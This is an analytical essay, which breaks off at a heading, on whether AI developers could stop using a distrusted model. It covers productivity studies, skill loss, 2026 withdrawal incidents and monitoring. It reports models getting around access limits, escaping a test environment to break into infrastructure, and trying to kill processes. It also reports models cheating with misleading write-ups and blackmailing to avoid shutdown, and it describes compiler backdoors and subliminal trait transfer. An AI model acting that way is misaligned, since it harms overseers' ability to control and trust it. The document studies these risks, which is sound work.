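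The method relies on the assumption that early and late adopters would otherwise have developed similarly. Chen and Stratton argue that the timing depended largely on how long security checks, legal approval and small pilots took. This is reasonable, but better-run firms may get through those steps faster. The estimates also average over everyone at a firm, including people who barely used the new tools. Staff at frontier developers use agents much more heavily, including for review, so the 12% limit doesn't apply to those companies, but finished work there probably still grows much less than code.

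### Going back to an older model

Most of this research compares working with AI to working without it. That is the wrong comparison for a frontier developer that distrusts only its newest model, because its staff could go back to an older model and lose less than they would by giving up AI entirely.

On one question in METR's survey of 349 workers, the median respondent estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. These estimates roughly imply that going back to the previous year's AI would reduce the value of their work by 35%, while giving up AI completely would reduce it by 50%. The median respondent expected AI to make their work 2.5 times as valuable in March 2027. If that is right, going back a year then would reduce the value by only 20%, while working without AI would reduce it by 60%.

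These percentages depend on people's memories and forecasts. They also combine the effect of better models with the effect of practice. Someone who went back to the models of March 2025 would know much more about how to use them than they did then, so the loss might be smaller than 35%. A team that had rebuilt its tools and habits around newer agents might lose more, at least in the first few weeks.

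METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment in which participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a fine-tuning script (a program that gives an existing model further training). METR randomly assigned them to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, which makes them 1.8 times as fast.

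If all of a developer's work followed this pattern, falling back from Fable 5 to Opus 4.6 would cut its output by 45% (1 − 4.4 ÷ 8). That is more than the survey suggests for a full year, even though Opus 4.6 was recent enough that Anthropic was assessing its risks in February 2026. Falling back to Opus 4.6 would still be much better than having no model.

The pilot covered a single task with an easily measured goal, the kind of work that suits AI best. The time needed to reach a given result also does not measure the result's value. The easiest improvements to a script usually come first, so the people with Opus 4.6 may have ended the day only slightly behind. Nobody had to change models halfway through a project, as staff would in a real withdrawal. Still, a frontier developer could copy this design with its own staff and tasks, and the results would be more informative about the effects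 of withdrawal than another poll about working with no AI.

### Fading skills

If a developer distrusted every model it could use, its staff would have to do the work themselves, and they might have lost some of the skill to do it. Several of the 53 people Anthropic interviewed in 2025 worried about losing skills. They said that solving a hard problem by hand used to teach them how the surrounding system worked, and that they learned less about it when Claude gave them the answer directly. One no longer explored the settings of new tools and felt less expert in them as a result.

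Anthropic calls the wider problem a "paradox of supervision". People need coding skills to check Claude's work, but may lose those skills by having Claude do so much of the coding. One employee worried far more about this than about being able to work independently. Another described a proposal from Claude as "really smart in the dangerous way", meaning that only someone with experience would see what was wrong with it. Engineers also used Claude for work they had never been able to do well. For example, a back-end specialist built a complex user interface with it. Those engineers might notice if the result didn't work, but would be less likely to notice a subtle flaw.

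Others at Anthropic were much less concerned. Some said that they could still write the important kinds of code, or that testing ideas faster helped them learn. One admitted to "for sure atrophying" as a software engineer but thought the skills would come back if needed. Another said that worrying about getting rusty only made sense if coding might someday go back to how it was before capable AI, and didn't think it would. The withdrawal of a whole model family is such a case, even if it lasts only a few weeks. A few engineers practise for it in a small way by sometimes doing a task by hand that they know Claude could handle.

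Anthropic ran a randomized trial to test whether AI gets in the way of learning. The participants were 52 software engineers, mostly junior, who used Python regularly but didn't know Trio, a Python library for programs that handle several jobs at once. They had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio. One group had an AI assistant that could write the correct code on request, and the other did not. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

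The group with AI scored 50% on average, and the group without it scored 67%. Anthropic describes this as "17% lower", but the gap is 17 percentage points, which makes the AI group's score about a quarter lower. The largest difference was on questions about debugging, the skill people most need to catch an AI's mistakes. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

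The researchers also watched screen recordings and sorted people in the AI group by how they had used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Relied on it to find and fix errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
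| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

The groups are tiny, and people who ask good questions may just be better at learning. But the scores suggest that a company could preserve some skill without giving up AI if its staff took the time to understand the code they received. Staff at a frontier developer may have little time to do so, because agents there produce far more code than anyone can read.

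Loss of understanding could also make an older model less useful as a fallback. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. Claude rated how well each user seemed to understand the task. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 15% of those with expert users still ended in a success the researchers could verify, compared with 4% of those with novices. Novices also gave up more often.

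An older model would presumably run into trouble more often, so its users would need this kind of understanding more. The same data offer some reassurance, however, because most of the benefit came from being reasonably competent, with only a little more from being an expert. Knowledge of the subject also mattered more than a background in programming. An engineer who has forgotten some syntax but still understands the system could probably direct an older model quite well. (These are observational data, and experts may differ from novices in ways that the researchers couldn't account for.)

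None of these studies followed people long enough to measure how much skill they lose over years of working with agents. The learning trial quizzed participants minutes after a task that required learning something new, which is different from testing whether experienced engineers slowly forget old skills. One senior engineer at Anthropic felt fairly safe after learning to program "the hard way", but would have worried more at the start of a career. Even if none of its current engineers forgot anything, a frontier developer could therefore become less able to work without AI as people who had always worked with agents replaced them.

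## What happened when developers lost or paused a model

In 2026, several frontier developers stopped using a model, stopped training one, or lost access to a competitor's model. Unlike most of the surveys and trials, these events involved the developers' own staff doing their real work, although nobody planned them as experiments.

| Case | What stopped | How long | What staff still had | Published cost |
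|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, January | Use of Claude through the code editor Cursor | No end reported | xAI's own models | A "hit on productivity", with no figure |
| Anthropic, 12 to 30 June | Foreign employees' access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 18 days | All other Claude models | None |
| OpenAI, before 20 July | Internal access to a long-running model | Not stated | Older models | None |
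| OpenAI, July | All use of a research prototype | No end date announced | OpenAI's other models | None |
| OpenAI, from 20 July | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks, but longer for the largest run | Existing models and smaller training runs | "Great cost and delays", with no figure |
| OpenAI, from 7 August | Work with the Astra model that fell short of new security rules | Varied by project | Other models | Computing in one category fell by about 2% |

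Reinforcement learning is training in which a model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts it based on how well it scores. The companies themselves disclosed most of this information. The exception is xAI, whose loss became public because a journalist reported an internal memo.

### OpenAI's long-running model

The clearest example of a developer withdrawing a model because of its behaviour involves an OpenAI model that could work alone for very long periods. The model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim in geometry, and OpenAI allowed limited internal use of it under monitoring. According to OpenAI, earlier models stopped and reported back when they hit a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. In one case, it was told to post results only on Slack, but it got past the limits on outside access and published them on GitHub. OpenAI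 paused access after several such incidents.

Before restoring the model, OpenAI wrote new tests based on the incidents and trained the model to remember its instructions better over long sessions. It also built a monitor that follows a whole session and can interrupt it, because steps that look acceptable one at a time can add up to something nobody would have approved. The company then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity.

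An outsider might have judged some of it more harshly. In one of the missed cases, the model tried to shut down every process it had permission to stop on the machine it was using, and the command failed only because it timed out. The replays are also a rough test, since a model doesn't do the same thing every time. OpenAI reported on 20 July that it had seen no serious breach since access returned several weeks earlier.

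OpenAI did not say how long the pause lasted or how much work it disrupted. The disruption was probably small, because few people could have built their working habits around a model with limited access, and anyone who needed an agent could still use older models. OpenAI can therefore withdraw a model over its behaviour, fix it and bring it back, at least when little work depends on it.

The pause did not undo the work that was already public. The results on GitHub were an entry in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but other contestants had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries cite it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 produced one of the six while another company was testing the model. The method was a harmless improvement to training, but if it had contained a subtle fault,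 OpenAI could not have removed it from a competitor's results.

### The research prototype

In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for hacking ability escaped the test environment and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An internal research prototype was responsible for most of this. On 28 July, OpenAI (2026) said it had deactivated the prototype, encrypted it and removed its researchers' access to it.

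This was the most complete of the withdrawals, since OpenAI gave no date for the model's return, but it was probably also one of the easiest to cope with. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the prototype as comparable in scale to the already released GPT‑5.6 Sol and dates the start of its reinforcement learning to May or June. OpenAI never meant to release the prototype. Its loss would have disrupted the work of anyone studying it, but few people could have come to rely on it for other work within a couple of months.

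GPT‑5.6 Sol also took part in the intrusion, in a smaller role, but OpenAI announced no withdrawal of Sol. Treating the two models differently was reasonable. The test had run without the safeguards that protect released products, and OpenAI later found that ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software could cut a model's tendency to attack infrastructure in such tests more than a hundredfold. Still, the company withdrew a model that few people needed and kept one that many people used, so its response is poor evidence of what it would do if a model central to its own work behaved as the prototype had.

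OpenAI was also slow to recognise that it had a reason to deactivate the model. One of its teams noticed an agent getting unauthorised internet access in late May, but the people who led the response to a first security incident in early July didn't understand the significance of what the agents had been doing. They made repairs, and testing resumed. About two months passed between the first sighting and the deactivation, which suggests that delays in recognising a problem may matter more than how long it takes to switch a model off.

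Other OpenAI models besides the prototype also had problems. The journalist Alex Heath, quoted on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog thezvi, reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had described "various degrees of misalignment" in the company's unreleased models. Mowshowitz reasoned that either the fault had arisen in models with no exposure to the events behind the incident, or OpenAI had kept exposed models without rolling them back to an earlier state. The company hadn't explained which. Either way, related models may have shared the fault, which would make it much harder to find a fallback. OpenAI responded to the wider problem by slowing its training and monitoring its models more closely, and it kept using the rest of the model family.

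### Two weeks without reinforcement learning

Training was the work most disrupted at OpenAI. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the container service that its training runs used, which provided sealed-off software environments where models could run code as they learned. OpenAI restored the service with heavy restrictions, and the computing used for reinforcement learning dropped sharply while teams adapted their work. During this period, the company also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

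OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company also stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a limited form of code execution fairly quickly, then decided project by project what could restart. Some work was paused for two weeks, but the largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 26 August, more than five weeks after the shutdown. Smaller training runs and tests continued during that time.

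Work on customer products and other research also continued, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). Forlini calls the pause the first time OpenAI had paused parts of AI development over safety concerns. OpenAI had earlier paused use of the long-running model for safety reasons, but that model was already built.

OpenAI has not given a total cost. It moved staff to security, safety and alignment work, and it acknowledges great cost and delays to its frontier research. Experts told Fortune that the computing used to investigate the intrusion probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. That estimate excludes staff time and postponed training, which probably cost far more.

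OpenAI's new monitoring continues after the pause, and the company estimates that it adds about 20% to the inference computing of whatever it monitors. A developer that doubts a model can keep it and pay for such monitoring, or withdraw it and lose output. If monitoring costs less than the lost output and the developer believes it works, withdrawal will look like the worse choice. But OpenAI's monitoring relies partly on automated investigators, and the company expects models to do most of its security work soon. Such monitoring is worth less if the developer also distrusts the models that provide it.

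Nothing in OpenAI's accounts suggests that its staff lost the coding agents they used for their own work. They could presumably use existing models to help repair the systems, and the company reports investing in models that test its new defences with simulated attacks. The number of experiments per active experimenter also reached its record in August. OpenAI's pause is good evidence that a frontier developer can tolerate a few weeks' delay to its next model, but it is little evidence of whether the company could manage without its current one.

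### The restriction on Astra

OpenAI imposed its next restriction within days of the first warning. Tests in early August suggested that Astra, then unreleased, might have "critical" hacking ability. OpenAI calls this ability critical if a model can, for instance, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced a pause in all internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI had reached its conclusion the night before.

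The evidence was preliminary, and OpenAI had concluded only that it could not rule the ability out. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its safety framework required. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI was therefore restricting a model that might be too capable for its existing safeguards, rather than one whose aims were in doubt. In either case, the developer has to find something else to do the work.

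In the week after the restriction, the computing that OpenAI allocated to Astra-class models for reinforcement learning fell by 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall. OpenAI did not publish Astra's share of the total, but these three figures are enough to work it out. If *a* is Astra's share before the restriction, Astra lost 0.592*a* and the other models gained 0.172(1 − *a*). The gain was 85% of the loss:

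0.172(1 − a) = 0.85 × 0.592a

The solution is a ≈ 0.255, so Astra had held about a quarter of this computing. With the earlier total set at 100 units, the week looked like this:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra-class models | 25.5 | 10.4 | −15.1 |
| Other models | 74.5 | 87.3 | +12.8 |
| Total | 100.0 | 97.7 | −2.3 |

A restriction cut Astra's allocation by well over half but reduced the total by only about 2%. OpenAI's researchers reported anecdotally that they had found other uses for the computing.

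This is the only case with published numbers, but they cover the computing OpenAI used to train and experiment with Astra. They don't show whether staff needed a model to do their work.

Computing use is also an imperfect measure of output. Idle processors are expensive, so somebody will nearly always find a use for them, even if it is worth less than the original one. If an hour of computing spent on other models had been worth half as much to OpenAI's research as an hour spent on Astra, the total value would have fallen from 62.8 units to 54.1, or about 14%.

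The 59.2% fall also started from an unusually low allocation for Astra, and OpenAI describes it as a further fall. The shutdown on 20 July had disrupted reinforcement learning in general, and most of the computing Astra received between then and 6 August went to runs meant to test security and safety improvements. A restriction in an ordinary month might have displaced much more research. A single week is also too short to show whether researchers would run out of useful work to do with other models. On 18 August, a significant number of Astra projects were still waiting to move to more secure systems, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work first.

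The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* uses the same figures to argue that a safety restriction achieved little even inside a company that wanted it to work, since the total barely changed. That objection is fair if the aim is to slow AI development. But for a developer that needs to get rid of one particular model, it is encouraging that the work shifted so easily to other models, provided that those models can be trusted.

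### The foreign staff at Anthropic

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order that barred any foreign national from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) confirms that the order covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for all customers because it saw no other way to be sure of complying. Fortune (2026) reported that it did so late that evening.

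Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* reports that many of Anthropic's employees are foreign nationals. A substantial part of the staff therefore lost access to the company's best models for 18 days, with almost no warning. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, DW reported, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day.

The order did not affect any other Claude model, so staff could still use the rest. Constantin (2026) reports in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* that some outside testers, including the technology company Cisco, kept a preview version of Mythos, though the European Union's cybersecurity agency lost its access. This was the mildest kind of withdrawal, but METR's pilot experiment with Fable 5 and Opus 4.6 suggests that even this could set back work on some tasks. The loss was probably smaller here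 if staff switched to a model newer than Opus 4.6.

Unlike an ordinary withdrawal, the order also left Anthropic with fewer people to maintain Fable 5, because foreign employees who may not use the model presumably can't test, debug or monitor it either. Semafor suggested that such a rule, if it lasted, might make it illegal to develop frontier models at all, given how many foreigners work on them.

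Anthropic apologised to customers for the disruption but published nothing about the effect on its own work. It also didn't say whether its American employees could still use the models internally. If they could, the order was close to an experiment, because two groups at the company were doing similar work at the same time and only one lost the models. Anthropic could compare how each group's output changed, much as Chen and Stratton did with firms that adopted AI at different times.

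The comparison would have flaws. American employees may have taken over tasks that needed Fable 5, which would raise their output and lower their colleagues', so the measured gap would overstate the company's loss. Foreign employees may also be concentrated in certain jobs, such as research, where the models help more or less than elsewhere. Anthropic could still do the analysis, and it probably has the records to correct for some of these flaws, since it already tracks merged code and the tasks in which Claude takes part.

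### Competitors' models as a fallback

In January 2026, programmers at xAI found that Claude had stopped responding in Cursor, a code editor that offers models from several companies. According to VentureBeat, xAI co-founder Tony Wu told staff that Cursor attributed this to a new Anthropic policy for all its major competitors. Sherwood News' *Anthropic cuts off xAI’s access to its models for coding* quotes Wu as warning, "We will get a hit on productivity." But he also saw a benefit in the loss, because it would push xAI to develop its own coding models.

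Wu predicted a loss, but no measurement of it has followed. He may have had good reason to expect one, because xAI trains its own frontier model, Grok, and its programmers probably wouldn't have used a rival's unless they found it better for some of their work. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* points out that outsiders learned of xAI's reliance on Cursor only because of the ban. Other developers may have similar dependencies that outsiders won't learn about until access is disrupted.

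Google has gone further in making a competitor's model part of its normal work, at least for a few people. For security reasons, it bars most employees from using Claude Code or Codex, according to a Bloomberg article excerpted in Slashdot's *Google's Internal Politics Leave It Playing Catch-Up On AI Coding*. A former employee told Bloomberg that employees can request an exception if they have a business case. The Google DeepMind staff who use Claude Code include teams that work on Gemini. Business Insider's *A new fault line has emerged inside Google* describes tension between employees with access to Claude and those without it, while managers are pressing everyone to use more AI.

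Google DeepMind's arrangement is the best available evidence that a competitor's model can serve as a fallback, because some of the people best placed to investigate Gemini already work with Claude. Claude would also be less likely to share a fault specific to Gemini's training. But it could have faults of its own, and Google would be less likely to find them because it can't inspect how Anthropic trained Claude.

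Extending this arrangement to the whole company would be harder. Google would have to let a competitor's model read much more of its private code, which is presumably one of the security concerns behind the ban. Anthropic would also need enough computing to serve thousands of heavy users at short notice. In May 2026, Dario Amodei said that Anthropic had planned for tenfold growth in revenue and usage but had seen something closer to eightyfold, and the company was renting computing from SpaceX and xAI. (Evidently xAI could still do business with the company that had cut off its programmers four months earlier.)

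Bloomberg also reported that some Google engineers were struggling to adopt AI coding at all. This is a problem for managers who want faster work, but those engineers could presumably carry on much as before if Google lost every model it used. When adoption is uneven, some of a company's engineers stay in practice at coding without AI.

A developer that falls back on another company's model can also lose access to it. The State of AI lists earlier cases in which Anthropic cut off other companies. In June 2025, Anthropic ended the coding company Windsurf's access to Claude with less than five days' notice, and later that summer it revoked OpenAI's API access in a dispute over benchmarking. A frontier developer in a crisis of trust would be asking its competitors for help. They might agree, especially at a high price, but xAI's experience shows that a developer can't count on their help without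 a prior agreement.

### Outages as natural experiments

Ordinary outages of coding assistants could also provide evidence. They happen without warning and affect staff whether or not they volunteered for a study, which avoids METR's problem of developers refusing to work without AI. A company could compare the work its staff completed on days with an outage and on similar days without one.

The results of a short outage would be hard to apply to a real withdrawal, though, because people behave differently when they expect the model back soon. If an agent goes down for two hours, an engineer might review colleagues' code that she had planned to review in the afternoon, then hand her coding tasks to the agent once it returns. Her output for the day would be the same as usual, even if she couldn't do most of those tasks without the agent. A short outage can also make dependence look worse than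 it is. If her project stops because nobody has set up another model, the company might record a total loss for those two hours, although it could have switched models by the following morning.

An outage of a few days would separate these effects better. Staff have probably found a workable substitute if output falls on the first day but recovers by the third while the assistant is still down, and probably haven't if it stays low. The company would also have to check what work they postponed, since a team can keep up its number of completed tasks for a while by choosing the easy ones.

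The same expectation affects the larger cases. Anthropic told customers that it believed the June order was a misunderstanding and that it was working to restore access as soon as possible. Its foreign employees could reasonably have put off their most demanding tasks, and OpenAI's researchers could have done the same with experiments that needed Astra. A developer that withdrew a model because it no longer trusted the model could not give a return date, and its staff would eventually have to do the postponed work some other way.

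### A longer loss of every related model

In all these cases, the people who lost a model could switch to another capable one that their company still trusted, or at least still used. Anthropic's foreign staff had the other Claude models, OpenAI had the models it hadn't restricted, and xAI had its own models. Except for xAI's loss of a competitor's product, the interruptions to models that staff are known to have used for work were also short or affected only some of the staff. Under these conditions, a frontier developer can evidently withdraw a model and keep working.

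No developer has gone for months without its whole family of models, which would be a much harder test. At Anthropic, for example, this would also remove the older Claude models that served as a fallback in June. The company might avoid much of the loss at first by delaying difficult projects and relying on work Claude had already finished. After a few months, however, some of the code Claude wrote would need changes, and staff would have to make them with a competitor's model or by hand. Meanwhile, Anthropic would have to investigate what was wrong with Claude without Claude's help.

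The June order could have been a small version of this test if it had covered every Claude model. Anthropic's foreign employees would then have spent 18 days working with other companies' models, if those companies allowed it, or without AI.

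## Arguments about whether a developer would stop using a model it distrusted

No developer has yet had to decide whether to keep using a model that is central to its work but whose aims it seriously doubts. Five arguments suggest that a developer in this position would hesitate to stop, or would gain less by stopping than it hoped. They concern what the developer would lose by withdrawing the model, flaws that related models share, the work a model leaves behind, the use of a model to check itself, and competition.

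### High costs and unclear evidence

The argument from cost has three premises:

1. The more a model contributes, the more its developer loses by withdrawing it.
2. The more the developer stands to lose, the stronger the evidence its managers will want first.
3. Evidence that a model has bad aims is rarely strong.

A developer will probably keep using the models it depends on most, even after a warning. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, asked in 2024 whether even catching AIs trying to escape would lead developers to stop using them.

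A simple comparison links the cost to the evidence. Let *p* be the probability that the model has dangerous aims, *H* the harm if it does and stays in use, and *W* the withdrawal cost. Withdrawing the model is worth it if *p* × *H* is greater than *W*, or in other words if

p > W ÷ H

If withdrawing a model would reduce a developer's output by 160 units, and the harm from keeping it would be as bad as losing 1,600, the developer should withdraw it once the probability of that harm passes 10%. If withdrawal would reduce output by three times as much, the threshold would rise to 30%.

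However, the harm would probably rise with the cost, because a model that does more of the work usually has more ability and more access, and could therefore do more damage. If *W* and *H* both double, the threshold stays at 10%, so greater dependence doesn't automatically justify waiting for better evidence. It does make waiting more tempting for managers who think mainly of their own company, because the company bears the whole withdrawal cost immediately, while most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people. A company that counted only a quarter of the harm would wait until the probability reached 40%.

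Evidence of bad aims is hard to interpret because models also misbehave for more ordinary reasons. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes models that quite commonly cheat on very difficult tasks during long runs as agents and don't make the cheating clear in their reports. An engineer who sees this every week will probably blame the next case on sloppy training, and will usually be right. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an article from the think tank CSIS, Musheno notes that models in staged tests have hidden their abilities, weakened oversight and used coercion, but warns that this isn't evidence that released models are malicious. A manager who wanted to keep using a model could fairly cite that warning.

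Suppose a developer thinks there is a 1% chance that its model has dangerous aims, and then sees an incident that is three times as likely if the model has such aims as if it doesn't. The odds rise from 1:99 to 3:99, or about 3%, which is well below the 10% threshold. To reach that threshold, a single incident would have to be 11 times as likely if the model had dangerous aims. Three incidents like the first would raise the probability to about 21%, but only if they were independent, and they wouldn't be if one badly designed reward had caused all three. A developer can also make the opposite mistake of explaining away each incident on its own and never considering them together.

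The best reply is that developers act before they have proof. OpenAI paused or restricted several models in 2026, in one case on preliminary evidence. A developer can usually switch to an older model, which limits the disruption. A pause of a few days disrupts work less than a permanent withdrawal, so it takes less evidence to justify, and the developer can use the time to look for more evidence.

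OpenAI now has a rule for pausing an activity when a serious security breach is suspected but not confirmed. OpenAI says its new monitoring uses detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass anything worrying to more thorough automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. The rule covers only a single activity, though, and pausing one training run is much less disruptive than withdrawing a model from thousands of staff.

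OpenAI leaves more to the individual user of its long-running model. When the monitor interrupts a session, the user inspects what happened and can let the model continue if the alarm was false. The user knows the task best but is also waiting for it to be finished.

### Flaws that related models share

An older model is a poor fallback if the fault comes from something the whole model family shares, such as its training data or methods. The developer would then have to withdraw both models and lose far more output, or keep using the older one, which it would have almost as much reason to distrust.

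Whether this argument holds depends on where the fault came from.

| Origin of the fault | The previous model | A competitor's model |
|---|---|---|
| A bug or a bad batch of data in one training run | Probably free of it | Probably free of it |
| Data or methods that the model family shares | Suspect | Probably free of it |
| Methods that most developers use | Suspect | Suspect |
| Training on the output of a faulty earlier model | Suspect if it produced that output or also learned from it | Probably free of it, unless it learned from the same output |

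A developer may not know which row describes its situation. It can learn something by giving the older model the test that revealed the newer one's misbehavior. Suppose the newer model misbehaves in 5% of runs and the older one in none of 100. If the older model misbehaved at the same rate, the chance of this result would be less than 1% (0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006). But the older model may have behaved well only because it got stuck before it reached the point where the newer one went wrong. Redwood Research finds that cheating and similar problems occur mostly on larger and more difficult tasks, which an older model is least likely to complete.

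That weakness is also the best reply to the argument, because a developer that doubts an older model's aims can still rely on the limits of its abilities. METR (2026), in its review of Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, lists the claims behind the company's case that the model was safe. One was that Anthropic had found no evidence of dangerous goals. Anthropic also considered the model very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from its tests, and thought that limits on its long-term planning and hidden reasoning would make ambitious harmful action very difficult. If Anthropic later found a fault in all its recent models, it would have to give up the claim about goals, but the two claims about ability might still justify using Opus 4.6. Limited ability is a better safeguard against elaborate sabotage than against careless or misleading work, which takes less ability.

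Many faults are also absent from earlier models. OpenAI's long-running model looked for ways around restrictions, whereas its predecessors had stopped when they reached them, so the older models were a reasonable fallback even though they came from the same company.

If a developer distrusts its whole model family, its only alternative besides people is another developer's model, which could have a similar weakness. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which models from across the industry misbehaved in experimental scenarios, for instance by blackmailing a user to avoid being shut down. The new report adds four kinds of failure in frontier models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. A developer should therefore test a competitor's model for the same fault before relying on it, although similar behaviour doesn't prove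 a common cause.

### What a withdrawn model leaves behind

When a developer switches a model off, it still has the code the model wrote, the training data it produced and any later models trained on that data. Some flaws in these may be impossible to find by inspection. If so, they can keep affecting the developer's work after it stops using the model.

Programmers have known a version of this problem for decades. Ken Thompson, in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, his 1984 lecture on receiving the Turing Award, described how to hide a back door in a compiler, the program that turns the source code people write into the machine code that computers run. Programmers often write a compiler in the language it translates, so they use an existing copy of the compiler to build the next one. An attacker could exploit this in three steps:

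1. Change the compiler's source so that, whenever it translates the program that checks passwords, it adds a secret password.
2. Add a second change, so that whenever the compiler translates its own source, it puts both changes into the new copy.
3. Build and install this compiler, then delete both changes from the source.

From then on, the source code of both programs is clean, but every new copy of the compiler built with the old one still contains the back door. Daring Fireball's *Ken Thompson* (2015) quotes Thompson's moral that no amount of checking source code will protect people from using untrusted code.

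Most of what a model writes is ordinary source code that people and other models can read, unlike the backdoor in Thompson's compiler. Thompson's attacker also knew which program to target and planned the attack carefully. The comparison fits training data better. A developer can read the examples used to train a new model but can't read the finished weights in the same way, so the model may be compromised even if the examples look clean.

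Cloud and colleagues found in 2025 that a model can pass a trait to another model through data that seems unrelated to the trait, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, for example, and have it continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discard answers that contain anything except numbers and train a "student" model on the rest. The student never sees the instruction about cats, but when asked for its favourite animal, it sometimes says cats.

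If dangerous aims could pass between models in the same way, a developer that removed every suspicious sentence from a model's output before training on it might still pass those aims to the next model. The published results are far from showing that this can happen.

Nief and colleagues found that the effect depends heavily on the method of training. Their experiments used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap way to adjust an existing model. It leaves the original weights *W*₀ frozen and adds a small correction:

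W = W₀ + (α ÷ r) × BA

Here *B* and *A* are two narrow tables of numbers that training adjusts, *α* sets the size of the correction, and the rank *r* sets how complex the correction can be. A table of 4,000 by 4,000 weights has 16 million entries, but a correction of rank 8 has 8 × (4,000 + 4,000) = 64,000 numbers to train. Nief and colleagues suggest that, at some ranks, the student matches the teacher's numbers in a way that also gives it the teacher's preference.

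In one experiment, a small Qwen model was trained on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves. Before training, the student mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training with LoRA, it mentioned them in 50.4% of its answers at rank 32, but only 10.3% at rank 512. When all of the model's weights were adjusted instead, the effect disappeared for every animal tested.

Subliminal learning also depended on context. The 50.4% figure came from tests that began with the same standing instructions as the training examples. Without those instructions, it dropped to 12.9%. The paper concludes that subliminal learning is an unstable way to transmit behaviour, and reports no sign of it in another model, Llama 3.1.

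This should reassure a developer that trains its next model by adjusting all the weights, but two of the findings are less reassuring. When the instructions in training and testing named ChatGPT instead of Qwen, the trained student mentioned wolves in up to 97.9% of its answers, so the effect can be very strong under some conditions. Companies often run a model with the same opening instructions every time, and could create such conditions by accident. Cloud and colleagues also reliably found the effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which they trained through OpenAI's own service. OpenAI doesn't publish the service's training method, so outsiders can't tell whether LoRA explains those results.

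*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (October 2026) adds that students often pick up traits related to the teacher's as well as the teacher's own. These related traits formed clear clusters across the models and kinds of data studied. If the same held for faults that matter, a developer that checked a new model only for the exact fault it had found in the old one might miss a related one. But a hidden plan is very different from a favourite animal or colour, and neither paper shows that a plan can be passed on this way.

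A withdrawn model could still influence a project without a hidden channel, because its write-ups might remain in the project folder, where the replacement would read them and build on them. Redwood Research reports that when models cheat, other AIs that later work on the same project typically don't flag the cheating, probably because they are misaligned themselves and because the first model's misleading write-up has convinced them.

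Thompson's attack has a countermeasure, which suggests one for AI. A note in an annotated edition of Thompson's lecture points to the method, which comes from a doctoral dissertation and is now known as diverse double-compiling. The checker compiles the suspect compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source again. The final product should match the suspect compiler exactly, because two clean builds of the same compiler should translate the same source in the same way. A hidden back door would show up as a difference. The second compiler can be imperfect, as long as it doesn't contain the same back door.

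A developer could check a piece of critical code written by a model it distrusts by having an unrelated model rewrite it and comparing how the two versions behave. This kind of check would be much less exact for a whole trained model. Training involves chance, so two runs on slightly different data produce different weights even when neither was tampered with, and a difference between them doesn't prove tampering. A more reliable way to remove the distrusted model's influence is to go back to a version of the newer model from before it learned from the distrusted model's output, and retrain it without that output. This would be expensive, and it works only if the developer knows which data the distrusted model produced.

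### Checking a model with itself

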